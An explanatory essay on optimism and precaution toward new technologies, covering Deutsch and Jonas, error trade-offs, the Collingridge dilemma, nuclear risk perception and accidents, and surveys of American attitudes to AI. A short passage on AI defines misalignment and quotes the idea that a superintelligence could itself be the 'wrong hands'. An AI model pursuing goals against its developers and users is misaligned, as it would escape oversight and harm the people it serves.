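# Optimism and precaution in judging new technologies, from nuclear power to artificial intelligence

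## What optimism and precaution mean when a technology is new

Optimism and precaution are two ways of acting on a technology whose effects nobody yet knows. An optimist lets the technology go ahead and expects people to deal with any trouble it brings. Precaution means acting to prevent a possible harm before there is proof that it will occur, for instance by delaying, restricting or banning a product. Governments, companies and the public faced this choice with nuclear power and then genetically modified crops, and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI). Because the first decisions come before the evidence, they depend heavily on people's hopes and fears.

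### Blind optimism and blind pessimism

The physicist David Deutsch defined the two extremes in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Blind optimism is acting as if one knew that bad outcomes would not happen. Blind pessimism is "avoiding everything not known to be safe" (as quoted by the business news site Bizcommunity). Deutsch equates blind pessimism with the precautionary principle, though most versions that governments have written into law are milder.

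Deutsch thinks the extremes of optimism and precaution make the same mistake. The builders of the Titanic called it practically unsinkable. Someone who bans whatever lacks proof of safety assumes, just as confidently, that the unknown will bring disaster. "Both are prophetic," Deutsch writes in a line quoted in Noah's *The Four Futures*, because both attitudes require knowledge of what people will discover later, which nobody can have. He gave Walker an example, which Walker repeats in *Against Bayesianism*. Anyone forecasting the world's energy supply in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity. A forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming would still have missed the environmental movement that turned people against reactors, and might have concluded that carbon dioxide would never build up in the air.

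Deutsch's own position, which he calls the principle of optimism, is that insufficient knowledge causes all evils. He argues that if no law of physics rules something out, only ignorance of how to do it can stand in the way. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics prevents that object from becoming a healthy person, so there is a cure to find. *The Bright Side*, an extract from the book, therefore describes optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". On this view, people fail because they did not know enough in time. Deutsch told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that reason and science can supply the missing knowledge.

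Deutsch illustrates this with an old story. A prisoner sentenced to death wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. When a fellow prisoner asks why he made such a bargain, he replies that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, he might die himself, or the horse might talk. Deutsch's point is that the prisoner has left room for ideas he has not had yet. The prisoner also faces a deadline, and his cleverest move was to postpone the execution.

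### Errors that leave nobody to learn from them

People learn by trial and error only if someone survives the error and has time to use the lesson. An existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, threatens this way of learning. *Endgame Philosophy* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term narrowly in 2002, excluding worldwide disasters that cause mass suffering but that humanity can endure.

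Read strictly, the principle of optimism survives this objection, but only because it is such a weak claim. If humanity dies of something it could have learned to prevent, insufficient knowledge was the cause. Deutsch accepts that some problems cannot be solved with the time and resources available. In the debate *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), the astronomer Martin Rees raised a different difficulty, since he was hopeful about technology but gloomy about politics. Deutsch can answer this too, because he counts political and moral knowledge as knowledge, but a principle that explains every failure in the same way gives little help in choosing what to do next. The practical question is whether going faster or slower makes it more likely that people learn how to prevent a disaster before it happens.

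Deutsch favours faster progress. Bostrom had compared invention to drawing beads from an urn, where white beads are beneficial technologies and a black one destroys civilisation. Deutsch told Walker that every white bead drawn reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge, especially fundamental knowledge, protects people from dangers they have not yet thought of. He pointed to the other human species, all extinct, and to past civilisations that a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved, and said that none of them died of too much science. He is not a blind optimist in his own sense of the term, because he thinks the world does too little about artificial pandemics and wants people to learn how to build nuclear-powered spacecraft before anyone sights an asteroid that would make them necessary.

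The historical part of this argument is weakest on human extinction, where it matters most. When an earlier civilisation fell, others survived elsewhere, and no earlier civilisation had the means to kill everyone. No record of human extinction could exist for people to consult, and Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on the dangers of AI, suspects that people underrate the risk for that reason. The claim about the beads depends on the order in which discoveries come, because a vaccine technique helps against an engineered virus only if it is ready when the virus is. *Book Review*, a long summary of Deutsch's book, lists among the book's objective moral truths his maxim that people should not close off the paths for correcting errors. Extinction closes all of those paths, so by that maxim a gamble with human survival needs a much better defence than a gamble with money, and on this point Deutsch is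 closer to his opponents than his tone suggests.

### Jonas and the priority of the bad forecast

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, reached the opposite default in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Dinneen (2014) traces his reasoning in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. Jonas argued that modern technology has effects that reach far into the future, and that people's ability to foresee them has not kept up. The possible effects include the end of humanity, or the loss of what makes a life human. Because the stakes are so large and foresight is so poor, he concluded that when forecasts conflict, people should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss. He based this rule on the axiom that nobody may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. The axiom does not cover ordinary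 gambles, which someone can lose and then start again.

Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear", a way of learning through fear. People know what they do not want sooner than what they want, so they discover what they value by imagining its loss. He meant a fear that people cultivate deliberately, on behalf of descendants they will never meet, rather than panic. He worried less about nuclear war than about slow ruin through growing production, consumption and population. Fear of nuclear war would mostly restrain people, but slow ruin arouses little fear.

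He also defended people whose predictions of disaster fail. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as saying that people prophesy doom "to avert its coming", and he thought it unjust to mock them afterwards because things turned out well. That is fair up to a point, but someone whose warning was simply wrong can say the same. When no disaster follows, one has to look at what people did in response to the warning before judging whether it was right.

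Jonas goes well beyond the precautionary principle in law. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) explains that lawmakers treat precautionary measures as provisional and adjust them as the science comes in. Jonas thought that the uncertainty would never go away, and that the mere possibility of the worst was enough to justify precaution, however unlikely it was.

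The argument is weakest here because most large choices carry possible catastrophes on both sides. A world that gave up nuclear-powered spacecraft out of fear could be destroyed by an asteroid or comet impact that they would have prevented. If possibility alone counts, the risk of catastrophe takes priority on both sides, so anyone choosing has to judge which catastrophe is more likely. Rupert Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* offers a narrower defence, which reserves precaution for threats whose downside could be indefinitely bad. Fewer cases then qualify, but the difficulty remains when both options carry such a threat.

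Critics also object on political grounds. Jonas wondered whether only a well-meaning tyranny could impose the austerity he thought necessary, and he entertained Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings about what may follow if people do not restrain themselves freely. Deutsch makes a similar charge against Bostrom, whose remedies for dangerous inventions he calls a recipe for totalitarianism.

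### False alarms and missed hazards

Deutsch and Jonas each fear a different mistake. A false alarm is restricting something safe, and a missed hazard is allowing something harmful.

| | The technology is safe | The technology is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| People allow it | They gain the benefits | Missed hazard |
| People restrict it | False alarm | They avoid the harm |

With a given amount of evidence, reducing missed hazards increases false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose a regulator has to rule on 1,000 new chemicals, of which 100 are harmful, and an imperfect laboratory test gives each a danger score from 0 to 10. If the regulator bans everything that scores above 7, it bans 60 harmful chemicals and 45 safe ones, which means 40 missed hazards and 45 false alarms. If it lowers the cut-off to 4, it bans 90 harmful chemicals and 270 safe ones, which means 10 missed hazards and 270 false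 alarms. The stricter rule prevents 30 missed hazards but adds 225 false alarms, or 7.5 for each missed hazard prevented. It is better only if an average missed hazard does more than 7.5 times as much damage as an average false alarm.

A better test could catch the same 90 harmful chemicals and ban only 45 safe ones. Deutsch's position is sound at its core, because new knowledge can reduce missed hazards and false alarms at once. Under Jonas's axiom, a missed hazard is so harmful that no number of false alarms outweighs it. A regulator who applied the axiom to all 1,000 chemicals would ban every one. It can only be a rule for the few technologies that could end humanity, and people have to identify those first.

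The errors also differ in how visible they are. A drug that injures patients makes the news, while patients who die waiting for a drug that regulators are still testing seldom learn that it would have saved them. Liking or disliking a technology further distorts how people compare the errors, through what psychologists call the affect heuristic.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The regulator in the example knew how many of the chemicals were harmful and how often the test went wrong. Such figures are rarely available for a new technology. Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrow sense, for cases where someone knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each, and "uncertainty" for cases where someone can list the outcomes but has no probabilities for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds ignorance, where even the list of outcomes is incomplete.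 According to the article, it is far from clear how a rational person should decide in such cases when the stakes are high, and precautionary principles are one proposal for how to do so. People use "risk" more loosely in everyday speech, and most of what they call existential risk is uncertainty or ignorance by these definitions.

Asteroids illustrate the difference. Deutsch told Walker that astronomers can calculate the chance of a strike by an object from the asteroid belt, because they have a good explanation of how such objects move. But he said nobody knows, or can estimate, the chance of a strike by an object from the Oort cloud, at the far edge of the solar system, or from beyond it.

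Some writers estimate the odds of global catastrophe anyway. Rees (2007), in *The Energy Challenge*, recalled his guess that civilisation had only a 50 percent chance of reaching 2100 without a disastrous setback. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, but claimed only that the order of magnitude was right. Deutsch would not use such figures to set priorities, because he regards them as prophecy presented as mathematics.

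He is right that writing a guess as a fraction does not make it a measurement, but people who decline to guess still have to decide. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed hazard does 99. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is harmful. Allowing it then has an expected harm of 99*p* and restricting it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so restriction does less expected harm whenever *p* is above 1 percent. A government that weighs harms this way and still allows the technology is acting as if *p* were below 1 percent, whether or not any official has named a figure. If officials state the figure, other people can at least challenge it.

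### The Collingridge dilemma

People who wait for better evidence about a new technology tend to get it when it is hard to use. Collingridge (1980) named this the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology*. Early on, people can still change a technology easily, but they cannot predict its social effects. By the time they can see the effects, the economy and daily life often depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

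*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why control over these risks weakens. The benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are delayed and spread over everyone. Those who benefit organise to defend the technology before those it harms notice the damage. For example, Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to reduce the pollution.

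Still, they did clean them up, and the article describes the dilemma as a tendency with many exceptions. Control has worked fairly well where a new technology does familiar kinds of harm, as when a new type of factory emits known pollutants. It has also worked where engineers build precaution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation, and where the danger comes from scientific research instead of a product already in use. Control is harder when the way of doing harm is newly discovered, when the risks depend on how people and governments react, and when the capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. AI has a good deal of all three problems. The article's optimism is also conditional, because regulating late and then catching up succeeds only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

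Collingridge preferred technologies that people could still change easily after discovering a mistake, rather than relying on better prediction. This advice fits Deutsch's maxim about correcting errors and requires less foresight than Jonas's rule. It also gives a practical way to test a new technology, by asking how hard it would be to change course in five or ten years.

### Terms from the debate about AI

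GCRI's *Miles Brundage Gives Online Lecture on Artificial General Intelligence* describes a lecture in which Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, applied the Collingridge dilemma to artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as intelligent as humans. Three other terms come up often. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a system that doesn't is misaligned. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

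Deutsch denied in 2011 that AI could ever outgrow human understanding. He argued that people can in principle explain anything, so humans and AIs will always be equals in every way that matters. In the same passage, he predicted that AIs would never search the internet by reading billions of documents for their meaning, because they would not want to do such work any more than people do. *Book Review* quotes the passage and calls his chapter on AI significantly outdated. His prediction is a forecast about future knowledge, which he himself warns against making. Language models now read and summarise documents on request, though Deutsch had in mind machines as creative as people.

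Others think that superintelligence would break the pattern of earlier technologies. Almost any technology can do harm in the wrong hands, but with superintelligence "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself", according to the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The encyclopedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, which quotes the line, also compares AI to space probes, which engineers have launched with catastrophic bugs despite knowing how hard it is to repair a probe after launch.

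## Nuclear power: how liking and dread shape judgements of risk

In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to make energy almost free. By the late 1970s some groups of Americans rated it riskier than smoking or driving. The dispute over reactors led engineers and psychologists to study how people judge risk, and much of the modern research began with their work.

### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear technology in the United States. He also predicted an end to great famines, safe travel at high speed and much longer lives. Supporters of the industry later argued that Strauss meant fusion, which the AEC was then researching in secret, not the fission that powers today's reactors. In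 *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's regulatory successor, reports finding nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. Days after the speech, when radio reporters asked about power from reactors, Strauss said that the day of unmetered electricity might be "close at hand". A year later he was far more cautious about fusion.

Power companies rejected the forecast. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because fuel makes up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were free, customers would still have to pay for the reactor, the wires and the staff. Strauss had said he was speaking for himself, and a former AEC commissioner recalled that nobody took him very seriously, but critics of nuclear power have quoted the forecast ever since.

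### Starr and the price of risk

As utilities ordered more reactors in the 1960s, the argument moved from cost to accidents. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, a former head of a reactor company who was then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a way to decide how safe a technology needs to be. He assumed that a society arrives at an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities through long trial and error. If so, researchers can use accident statistics to infer what risks people accept, without having to ask them. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences.

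For each activity, Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure and the money value of the benefit. He then plotted risk against benefit, separating activities that people choose, such as skiing, from those they can hardly avoid, such as living with electric power. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his conclusions that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, that the risk of dying from disease seems to serve as a yardstick for other risks, and that the acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit. Under this last rule, people would accept about eight times the risk from a technology that brings twice the benefit.

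The factor of 1,000 set a strict standard for nuclear power, since people living near a reactor seldom chose to have it there. But Starr's method could lead to a very lenient one. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg went through the arithmetic in a Washington Post column in 1970. Starr counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and took that as the toll society accepts. He assumed that a reactor catastrophe would cause 10 fatal cancers per million people exposed. If a million people were exposed, a reactor could have one catastrophe every two and a half years and kill no more people than the conventional station. The owners would want fewer accidents, because they needed the plant to last 30 years to recover their money.

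Lederberg treated this as a hypothetical argument, but he objected that scientists did not know whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. By the same arithmetic, a catastrophe would be acceptable every 15 months if it caused five cancers and every 125 years if it caused 500. The calculation also left out genetic mutations and injuries to unborn children. Besides, Lederberg could pay for safer wiring at home, but he could not pay to reduce his risk from reactors, and he was not sure where he could emigrate to escape them.

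Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data and could not reproduce his curves. In their best fit for voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power 1.8, so doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities the power was roughly six, so doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 64. The involuntary curve was fitted to three points, after they dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Because the two curves cross, no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk holds at every level of benefit, and Otway and Cohen called any such number speculative.

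Starr's inputs were also unreliable. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would vanish without it. Otway and Cohen showed that using the industry's own output instead would give a figure of about $100. Starr had included caveats, but people who cited him often left them out. His idea that people mind a risk more when others impose it on them has held up better than his numbers, but accident records could not show how much more they mind it, or why. The records show which risks people ran, but not whether they understood those risks. For example, people who took up smoking in 1940 did not knowingly accept a risk of lung cancer.

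### Asking people instead

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, with three colleagues, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The members rated the benefits and present risks of each, and said how much the risk would have to change to be acceptable.

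The answers contradicted Starr's main assumption, that society had settled on a tolerable balance between risk and benefit. The members thought most of the risks were too high, and the present risks bore little relation to the benefits. But once the researchers adjusted each risk to the level the members would accept, it did rise with the benefit, as Starr had claimed.

The members also rated each item on nine features:

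- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- how far people can control it
- whether it is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or have a feeling of dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings were correlated. People who saw a risk as voluntary, for example, usually also saw it as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scores that can reproduce many correlated ones, reduced the nine features to two factors. One separated new and poorly understood hazards from familiar ones, and the other rose with dread and the likelihood of death. In later studies with more hazards and features, Slovic and his colleagues called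 them "unknown risk" and "dread risk". Dread here means the cluster of features (uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary, fatal) that makes a hazard feel worse than its death toll alone would suggest. Nuclear power scored near the top on both factors. Researchers have since used similar ratings to study attitudes to AI.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein extended the comparison in *Rating the Risks* (1979). They asked 40 League members, 30 college students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 experts in risk assessment to give the least risky of the 30 items a score of 10 and to scale the others from there, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987) made the resulting rankings famous. In this selection, 1 is the riskiest of the 30:

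| | League of Women Voters | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Non-nuclear electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The groups agreed on much, including guns and cigarettes, but they disagreed about radiation. Laypeople feared it from reactors and hardly at all from X-ray machines, while the experts did the reverse. Laypeople also differed among themselves, with the club members ranking nuclear power well below where the students did. Because the groups were small and recruited mostly from local organisations, the exact ranks matter less than the gap between 1 and 20.

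The researchers then compared the ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that by "risk" they apparently meant deaths per year. The laypeople's ratings followed them only moderately. League members and students expected fewer deaths from nuclear power in an average year than from any other item on the list, but they judged its risk with a disastrous year in mind. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year brought a nuclear disaster, and more than 25 percent expected at least 100,000.

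### The affect heuristic

Slovic and others came to think that people often judge a thing's risks and benefits by how much they like or dislike it. Psychologists call this feeling affect, and this way of judging the affect heuristic. The heuristic is meant to explain how people reach a judgement, whereas dread only describes the hazards they fear.

Suppose someone asks a woman how risky nuclear power is. The question brings to mind images, perhaps of a mushroom cloud or an abandoned town, that give her a bad feeling. Working out accident rates would be slow, so she relies on that feeling and answers that the risk is high. If the next question is how beneficial nuclear power is, she relies on the same feeling and answers that the benefit is low. Someone who associates reactors with clean air and clever engineering would also answer from feeling, but would say that the risk is low and the benefit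 is high.

This would explain why people tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial, a pattern that had puzzled researchers for years. In reality, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because people tend to ban or abandon things that are dangerous and useless. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found a correlation of −0.85 between ratings of risk and benefit across 64 activities in a survey of young Swedish adults. (A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would be no relationship.) The correlation was −0.86 when one group rated only the risks and another only the benefits, so the pattern does not come from people comparing the two as they answer. However, the activities ranged from reading a book to taking ecstasy, so part of the correlation may reflect real differences in risk and benefit.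 The correlation was weaker among people who did well on a test that required them to override tempting wrong answers.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to test whether feeling lay behind the pattern. They reasoned that people in a hurry should rely more on their feelings. At the University of Western Australia, 54 psychology students rated 23 items on a computer, and 28 of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating before the computer began to beep. For each item, the researchers measured how closely higher risk ratings went with lower benefit ratings across participants. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For nuclear power, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.07, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Within individual students, the average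 correlation changed less, from −0.33 without time pressure to −0.45 with it. These differences are in the predicted direction, but they are weak evidence that feeling explains the pattern.

The other experiment tested the idea more directly. If one feeling produces both judgements, a fact about risk alone should also shift the judgement of benefit. Students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read only one kind of text, which described the technologies as high in risk, low in risk, high in benefit or low in benefit. The low-risk text on nuclear power described federal inspectors at every plant and a good safety record, and did not mention benefits. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating of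 the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

The averages fit the affect heuristic, but many individual answers did not. The texts moved the rating they were meant to move in only half of the 657 cases (219 students with three technologies each, though the paper elsewhere gives 213 students). In those cases, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45 percent of the time, did not change 31 percent of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23 percent of the time.

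Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect on the rating they did not mention:

| What the text said | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
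| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Telling people that a technology was not very useful did not make them think it more dangerous. They may have reasoned, sensibly, that nobody keeps a technology that is both useless and dangerous, or the information may have been too dull to affect their feelings.

Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that affect was the cause. Perhaps people take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", and answer both questions accordingly. The larger experiment does establish that opinions about risk and benefit influence each other. In a public argument over a technology, a campaign about accidents will therefore also lower people's estimate of the benefits, and an advertisement about benefits will also make the technology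 seem safer.

### Is dread a mistake?

Some of what laypeople dread about nuclear power is real but missing from annual death counts. A coal plant kills people steadily, while a reactor kills hardly anyone until it fails badly, so the average death toll in years without an accident is a poor measure of a reactor's risk. An accident can also empty a region. The Soviet authorities moved well over 100,000 people out of the area around Chernobyl in 1986, and around 160,000 left their homes after Fukushima. Death counts omit this displacement, as well as consent, which Lederberg cared about, and fairness to the people who will have to guard the waste long after others have used the electricity. The economist Allen Kneese, a practitioner of cost-benefit analysis, argued in *The Faustian Bargain* that such questions are ethical, and that his method could not answer them and might obscure them.

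Judgements of risk combine preferences with beliefs about facts, and it helps to separate the two. If one technology is certain to kill 100 people and another has a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases. Someone who prefers the certain 100 deaths because a society recovers more easily from scattered deaths than from the loss of a town has made no error. But believing that the chance is 20 percent when it is 1 percent is an error, however strong the feeling behind it.

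People are poor at judging tiny probabilities. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi wrote in *Risk Within Reason* (1990) that people have great difficulty distinguishing a risk of one in 10 million from a risk of one in 100,000, though the second is 100 times as large. The pro-nuclear essay *Nuclear Power*, published by Hoover Press, blames environmental campaigners for exploiting this difficulty. It says they took hypothetical accidents and their death tolls from the industry's risk studies but left out the very low probabilities.

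The affect heuristic also causes double counting. People who dislike reactors may rate the danger too high and the benefit too low, so their dislike counts twice when they weigh one against the other. Enthusiasts, including engineers and officials, make the opposite errors. Experts in 1979 had better figures on annual deaths than the public did, but for a reactor catastrophe, which had never happened, they had only a calculation, and some of the people who commissioned it wanted a particular answer.

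### The official odds

The calculation appeared in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it with Saul Levine of the AEC. They used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If a pump and its backup each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a single flood can stop both, the chance of losing both may be close to the chance of the flood.

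According to the NRC's history of the study, some AEC officials hoped that fault trees would prove reactors safe. Rasmussen's team greatly improved the method but had little data, and the summary stated the very low probabilities more confidently than the data justified. It put the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The anti-nuclear group WISE International recalls with scorn that the summary also suggested a person was more likely to be hit by a meteorite than harmed by a reactor accident. The AEC's earlier conduct had not earned it much trust. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts that the AEC kept another accident study unpublished until someone leaked it to the group in 1973.

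*Rating the Risks* compared lay fears with estimates from the Reactor Safety Study. That study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and about 45,000 cancers that would appear years later. It put the odds against such an accident at about two million to one in any year with 100 reactors running. An expectation of 10,000 deaths seems greatly exaggerated if only prompt deaths are counted. When the cancers are included, respondents who named tens of thousands of deaths were within the official range for a worst case. Those who expected 100,000 or more were still above it, and many laypeople probably also overestimated the likelihood of such an accident.

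In 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The committee praised the method but, according to a longer copy of the NRC's history, called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also thought that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The containment building held, and researchers have found no clear harm to public health. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks combined with human error as a main route to a melted core, but their summary played down this danger.

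Soviet officials were just as confident. In February 1986 the magazine *Soviet Life* quoted Ukraine's power minister as saying that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded that April. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Other estimates, which include the effects of small doses across Europe, run to tens of thousands of deaths.

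At Fukushima the missed hazard was a tsunami. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but managers put off acting on the result. The wave that struck in March 2011 was about 14 metres high. It flooded the emergency generators together, as in the example of the two pumps, and three reactor cores melted.

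By then the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At the official rate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, about 0.7 accidents would be expected, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent. There were three, not counting partial melts in several early reactors. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen's team studied two American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. Still, five cores melted in those three accidents, or one for every 2,900 reactor-years. That is about seven times the official rate, so the public was right to doubt it.

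### The cost of doing without

Even counting those accidents, nuclear power has killed far fewer people than the fuels it replaces. *Our World in Data*, a research site based in Oxford, estimates 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 18.4 for oil and 2.8 for gas, mostly from air pollution, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power, which is about the same as for wind and solar. (A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.) The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima but uses a low estimate of the cancer deaths from Chernobyl. Reactors had produced around 96,000 terawatt-hours by 2021, so nuclear power would have to have killed about 270,000 people to match the death rate of gas, and about 2.4 million to match that of coal. The usual estimates for Chernobyl are well below the figure for gas, and no serious estimate comes near the figure for coal.

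Fear of radiation has also killed people. More than 2,000 residents of Fukushima prefecture, most of them old, died from the strain of evacuation and displacement, while the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. Electricity prices then rose after Japan shut down its reactors. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led to at least 1,280 more deaths by 2014, because people heated their homes less in cold weather.

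Germany's closure of its nuclear plants is the best-studied case of a precaution that caused more deaths than it was likely to prevent. After Fukushima the government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set closing dates for the rest, the last of which shut in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate how the German grid would have run without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that this led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they estimated a lower total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from those deaths.

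A rough calculation shows how bad an accident would have to be to justify the closures. If cores melt at the historical rate of one in 2,900 reactor-years, eight reactors would have one meltdown in about 360 years. Over that time, 1,100 pollution deaths a year would add up to about 400,000. The closures would save lives only if the average meltdown killed more people than that, or more than 200,000 if the pollution estimate is double the true figure. Chernobyl, which had no proper containment building, probably killed a small fraction of either number. The calculation leaves out evacuated land, nuclear waste and the cost of the plants, and some Germans would accept a real sacrifice to be rid of those. It also assumes that coal replaced the lost nuclear power, but Germany could have closed its coal plants before its reactors.

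The people who breathed the extra coal smoke had not chosen to either. By Starr's reasoning, they should have objected to it as strongly as to a reactor. But coal smoke is familiar and kills people one at a time, and usually no one can tell which deaths it caused.

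## Artificial intelligence in opinion surveys: what the public and experts hope and fear

Surveys on AI measure how people feel about it, what they expect from it, and how fast they want it to develop. In 2026 Americans were more worried than excited about AI, but few wanted to stop it. Experts were more hopeful than the public in earlier surveys, although many AI researchers see some chance that AI will cause human extinction.

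### Five surveys of Americans

Many online polls rely on volunteers, who may differ from everyone else or answer carelessly. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center, which picks its respondents at random, asked the same question and found 3 percent. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) therefore compares only surveys that used random samples. It includes five from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, each with between 1,320 and 3,488 respondents. In all five, more people took a negative view of AI than a positive one.

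Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. In 2021, only 37 percent were more concerned than excited. But the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, which may have made AI sound more harmless. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years, when Pew changed the wording and ChatGPT appeared, so their effects cannot be separated. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising after those two years and reached 55 percent in 2026, a later rise that the change of wording cannot explain.

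Survey results also depend on which answers are offered. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked 1,397 people by telephone whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 55 percent said harm and 34 percent good. The negative share is close to Pew's, but the positive share is almost four times as large. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and both found only 9 percent positive. Many people who choose the middle answer probably lean towards good when they have to decide. The questions also differ in substance, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more worried than excited. Strong feelings are mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent extremely good.

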